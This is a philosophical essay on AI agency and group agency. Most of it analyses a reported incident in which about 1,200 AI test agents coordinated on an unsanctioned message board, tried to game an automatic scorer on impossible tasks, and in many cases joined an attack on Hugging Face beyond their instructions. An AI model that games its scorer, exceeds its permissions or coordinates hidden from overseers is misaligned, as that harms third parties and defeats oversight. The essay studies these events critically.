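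Sometimes a few words are enough to change the goal a model expresses. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is the standard example of a dangerous goal in stories about AI, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training gave Claude such a goal. In a related objection to Chalmers, Congdon doubts that a chatbot's quasi-beliefs amount to a psychological state if an instruction to play a villain can reverse them at once. He thinks only a few preferences, such as Claude's concern for animal welfare, persist across the whole model.

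So the right level of description may differ from goal to goal. In the two conversations about the car, the chatbot has opposite goals for the price, and each goal belongs to its own conversation. But it would probably refuse to help either customer poison a reservoir, and that refusal comes from training that both conversations share. We could describe this as two agents shaped by the same training or as one agent doing two jobs, and the evidence so far doesn't favour either description.

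What people write about AI systems may also affect which part of the system is the agent. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's early training text and found that the resulting assistant behaved worse. Descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* warns that human assumptions about identity could shape AI systems in the same way. If enough of a future model's training text described every conversation as a separate individual that must protect its own survival, its conversations might start to behave that way. A model that had mostly read about a single mind with many conversations might be more willing to let any one of them end.

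## Committees, companies and groups of AI agents

Whether a chatbot's many conversations are one agent or thousands resembles an older question about groups of people. A newspaper may report that a company wants to expand or that a court has changed its mind. These statements could be shorthand for what the directors or judges think, or they could be true of the company or court itself.

### A view that most members reject

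Suppose a company that runs delivery carts has a committee of three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who have to judge three claims. The first, *p*, is that orders will double next year. The second is *if p, then q*, where *q* is the claim that the company will need a second depot. The third is *q*.

| | *p* | If *p*, then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
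| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Ben expects orders to double but thinks the present depot can handle them. Chloe thinks the depot couldn't handle twice the orders, but she doesn't expect them to double. Yet a majority accepts that orders will double, and a majority accepts that this would require a second depot, but a majority rejects the depot. If the company acted on all three views, it would promise its customers deliveries that its own views imply it couldn't make.

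The committee can avoid this by voting on the first two claims and accepting the depot only if both pass. It then concludes that the company needs a second depot, although Ben and Chloe disagree. It could also vote on the depot directly, but then it would have to give up one of the first two claims, each of which most members accept. The three majority views can't all be true, so any procedure that gives the committee a consistent view on all three claims must overrule the majority on at least one of them.

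List and Pettit (2008), in *Group Agency and Supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgment on a claim can't in general be a function of its members' judgments on that claim. Suppose Chloe comes to agree with Ben about everything. The members still oppose the depot by two to one, but now only Ana thinks that doubled orders would require a depot, so the committee rejects the second claim and decides against building the depot. The committee's decision has changed, even though each member's judgment about the depot is the same as before.

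The committee's view still supervenes on its members' views, provided we count each member's views on all three claims and keep the voting procedure fixed. List and Pettit call this dependence "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise". On their account, group agency isn't mysterious, because the members' contributions settle the group's view, yet a group can still hold a view of its own. They don't count every joint activity as group agency. Strangers who avoid each other on a crowded pavement act on their expectations of one another, but they don't need a common view about anything.

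The committee would reach the same decisions if three people with exactly the same opinions replaced Ana, Ben and Chloe, so the current members are one of many possible implementations of it. A different voting procedure could reverse the committee's view on the depot, but the committee would be just as much an agent as long as the new procedure also kept its views consistent.

### Do only the members act?

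A critic can object that companies never do anything, because individual people carry out every action attributed to them. Ana signs the lease for the depot, Ben hires the staff and Chloe draws up the plans. List and Pettit can reply that Chloe's opinion of the depot doesn't explain why she is planning it, since she thinks it is unnecessary. She is planning it because the committee decided to build it. The critic can answer that Chloe's other attitudes explain her planning, since she believes the committee voted for the depot and intends to respect its votes.

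That answer seems right about what makes Chloe act, but it doesn't show that the company isn't an agent. A neuroscientist might explain each movement of Ana's hand without mentioning her goals, and few people would conclude that Ana doesn't act. By List's test for causes, the committee's decision also arguably made the difference. If the committee had rejected the depot, Chloe would not have drawn up the plans, and if she had resigned, somebody else would have done so.

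Unlike Ana's neurons, however, Chloe has an opinion about depots, and she could resign or delay the work. The members might also notice that their votes conflict and talk until one of them changes their mind. The committee would then not need to hold a view that most of them reject. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. If that account can explain everything a group does, there may be no need to treat the group as an agent too.

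### Companies and AI systems

List compared groups with AI systems in a 2021 article, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, and returns to the comparison at the end of his paper on free will. He holds that a suitably organised company can meet the same functional conditions for having beliefs and desires as an AI system can, but with "social as opposed to electronic hardware". As a realist, he takes these to be real capacities of the company. Economists already explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that maximise profit. List also cites Kendy Hess, who answers the worry that companies are puppets of outside forces by arguing that they act from their own motives and respond to reasons. List thinks a similar case can be made for AI.

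The comparison matters for liability. If an AI system makes its own decisions and causes harm, there may be no person it would be fair to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. List proposes, as summarised in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. The paper objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous. It adds that transferring liability could plausibly fill the gap only by holding a group responsible, which would need its own justification.

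*Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop description from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, notes that group agency is a sort of artificial agency, because people create and shape corporations. But unlike a computer's transistors, a company's members are agents before they become part of it. A group of AI agents is closer to a company in this respect, because each member may already be an agent.

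### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. An "agent" here is one run of a language model with its own task, tools and computing budget, whether or not it is an agent in any stricter sense. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR and at Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the agents began to communicate anyway, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't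 know what its agents were doing, so the company's staff can't have been directing them.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they shared the aim of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They also shared the belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI ran no such check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues studied the messages and the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to want clues about the scorer more than answers, though the attack itself was consistent with either goal.

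The agents divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random, and nine of them had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator had taken over notes and projects from an earlier agent that had the same task and a smaller budget. Other coordinators became more important during the attack, when agents specialised in "lanes".

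The agents also developed rules that let one of them "own" a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, received no reply and went ahead.

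Some agents took risks for the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. Several of the volunteers' runs ended early as a result. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the agents didn't free-ride and often helped their peers even when it did nothing for their own tasks. But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment decided against an ambitious version when its own turn came, because the risk to its task was too high and the benefit too small.

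Few agents dissented outright. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong picked out two exceptions. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another helped lead the attack but vetoed a plan that involved deceiving people.

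### One model, many agents or one group?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack could therefore be described as one model acting many times, which would help explain why the agents agreed so readily. They often understood very terse messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Two of them apparently devised the same way of organising replies independently, about five hours apart. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, so they may all have learned to help their peers.

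The shared model doesn't explain why the agents did different things. A copy that had read the messages might spend days on a joint project, while one that hadn't would carry on alone. The agents had separate tasks and budgets, and sometimes separate interests. A few offered to help another agent in return for the same help. Agents also overwrote each other's work and complained about it. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, at least 19 adopted a way to prove who had written a message. All this is easier to explain if we treat the copies as many agents.

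The case for a single group agent is that joint projects outlasted the agents that started them and achieved things that a lone agent probably couldn't have. But on List and Pettit's account, cooperation isn't enough, and we would also want to find the group holding a view that its members' own views on the same matter don't explain. The aim of fooling the scorer doesn't meet this condition, because an agent with an impossible task had its own reason to fool it. Neither does the mistake about the scorer, since each agent could have made it after reading the same research paper, as many did. Agents also helped others to their own detriment, but this might show only that each was inclined to help.

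The vetoes and holds come closer to group agency. The agent with the spare copy had a working file and a reason to use it at once, but it waited because of the team's rule. A small team with an owner and a working veto has a better claim to be a group agent than all 1,200 agents together. On the evidence so far, the best explanation of the incident seems to be that many agents had nearly identical training and some shared rules. Activity on the message board fell sharply on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. This is only weak evidence that the wider group had little organisation of its own, because a company would also struggle if it lost its managers and much of its staff overnight.

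Experiments could separate the three explanations better than the record of one incident can:

| Keep fixed | Change | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the tasks | Remove the messages from other agents | If the agents do much the same things alone, the shared model explains most of it |
| The messages and rules | Replace most agents with copies of a very different model | If the projects continue much as before, the organisation matters more than the model |
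| What each agent thinks of a plan | Reverse the group's decision on it | If the agents follow the decision against their own judgment, the group's view makes a difference |

These experiments would be hard to run on the agents from July. OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, and the investigators could not query it. Their transcripts also cover only agents that had some contact with the message board, so they can't be used to compare those agents with similar ones that never found it.

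The existing transcripts might still contain a case like the committee's. About 1,300 of them include the agents' reasoning, so researchers could search them for a decision that a team followed even though most of its members had privately judged it wrong. But the transcripts are too long for people to read in full. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and worry that it may have made them seem more coordinated than they were.

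The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The findings would help decide between the explanations, because a motive that comes from training should appear even in copies that have never interacted, while one that depends on the group should appear only when agents work together.

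### Agency as something others grant

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and to things, in social interaction, rather than a property of an individual. This status can vary with the observer and the setting. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat agency as something that a model, a run or a group either has or lacks, as every explanation so far does. They cite a study in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. They also point to languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark a boy who threw a rock differently from a boy who fell, which gives a clue to whom speakers regard as an agent.

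On this view, the useful question is when people start to treat AI systems as agents and hold them accountable, not whether the systems are becoming more agentic, which wrongly treats agency as a quantity. Timaite and Castelle take this question from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues. The sociologist Bruno Latour, by contrast, counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, even a hammer or a door closer. Timaite and Castelle object that approaches like Latour's neglect power and accountability. A company that persuades the public that its AI systems are agents may be able to deflect blame for what they do.

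That warning is reasonable for the July incident, because "Rogue agents attacked Hugging Face" draws attention away from the people who launched tens of thousands of agents, gave many of them impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. But we can hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the agents coordinated, just as an employer may be liable for what its drivers do even though the drivers are agents themselves.

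The relational view is most convincing for companies, because being treated as an agent is part of what enables a company to act as one. The committee's company can rent a depot in its own name only because the law recognises it as something that can sign a lease and be sued for the rent. If the law stopped recognising it, the same three people with the same voting procedure could no longer rent the depot in the company's name.

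The view is harder to apply to the 1,200 agents, because they were dividing up work and respecting vetoes before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, and no person had granted them any status. But they treated each other as accountable. They assigned responsibility, apologised for false alarms, and pressed one another to keep commitments. If attributions among AI agents count, a relational theorist could say that the agents granted each other agency. If only attributions by people count, they gained agency, at the earliest, when somebody found out what they had been doing.
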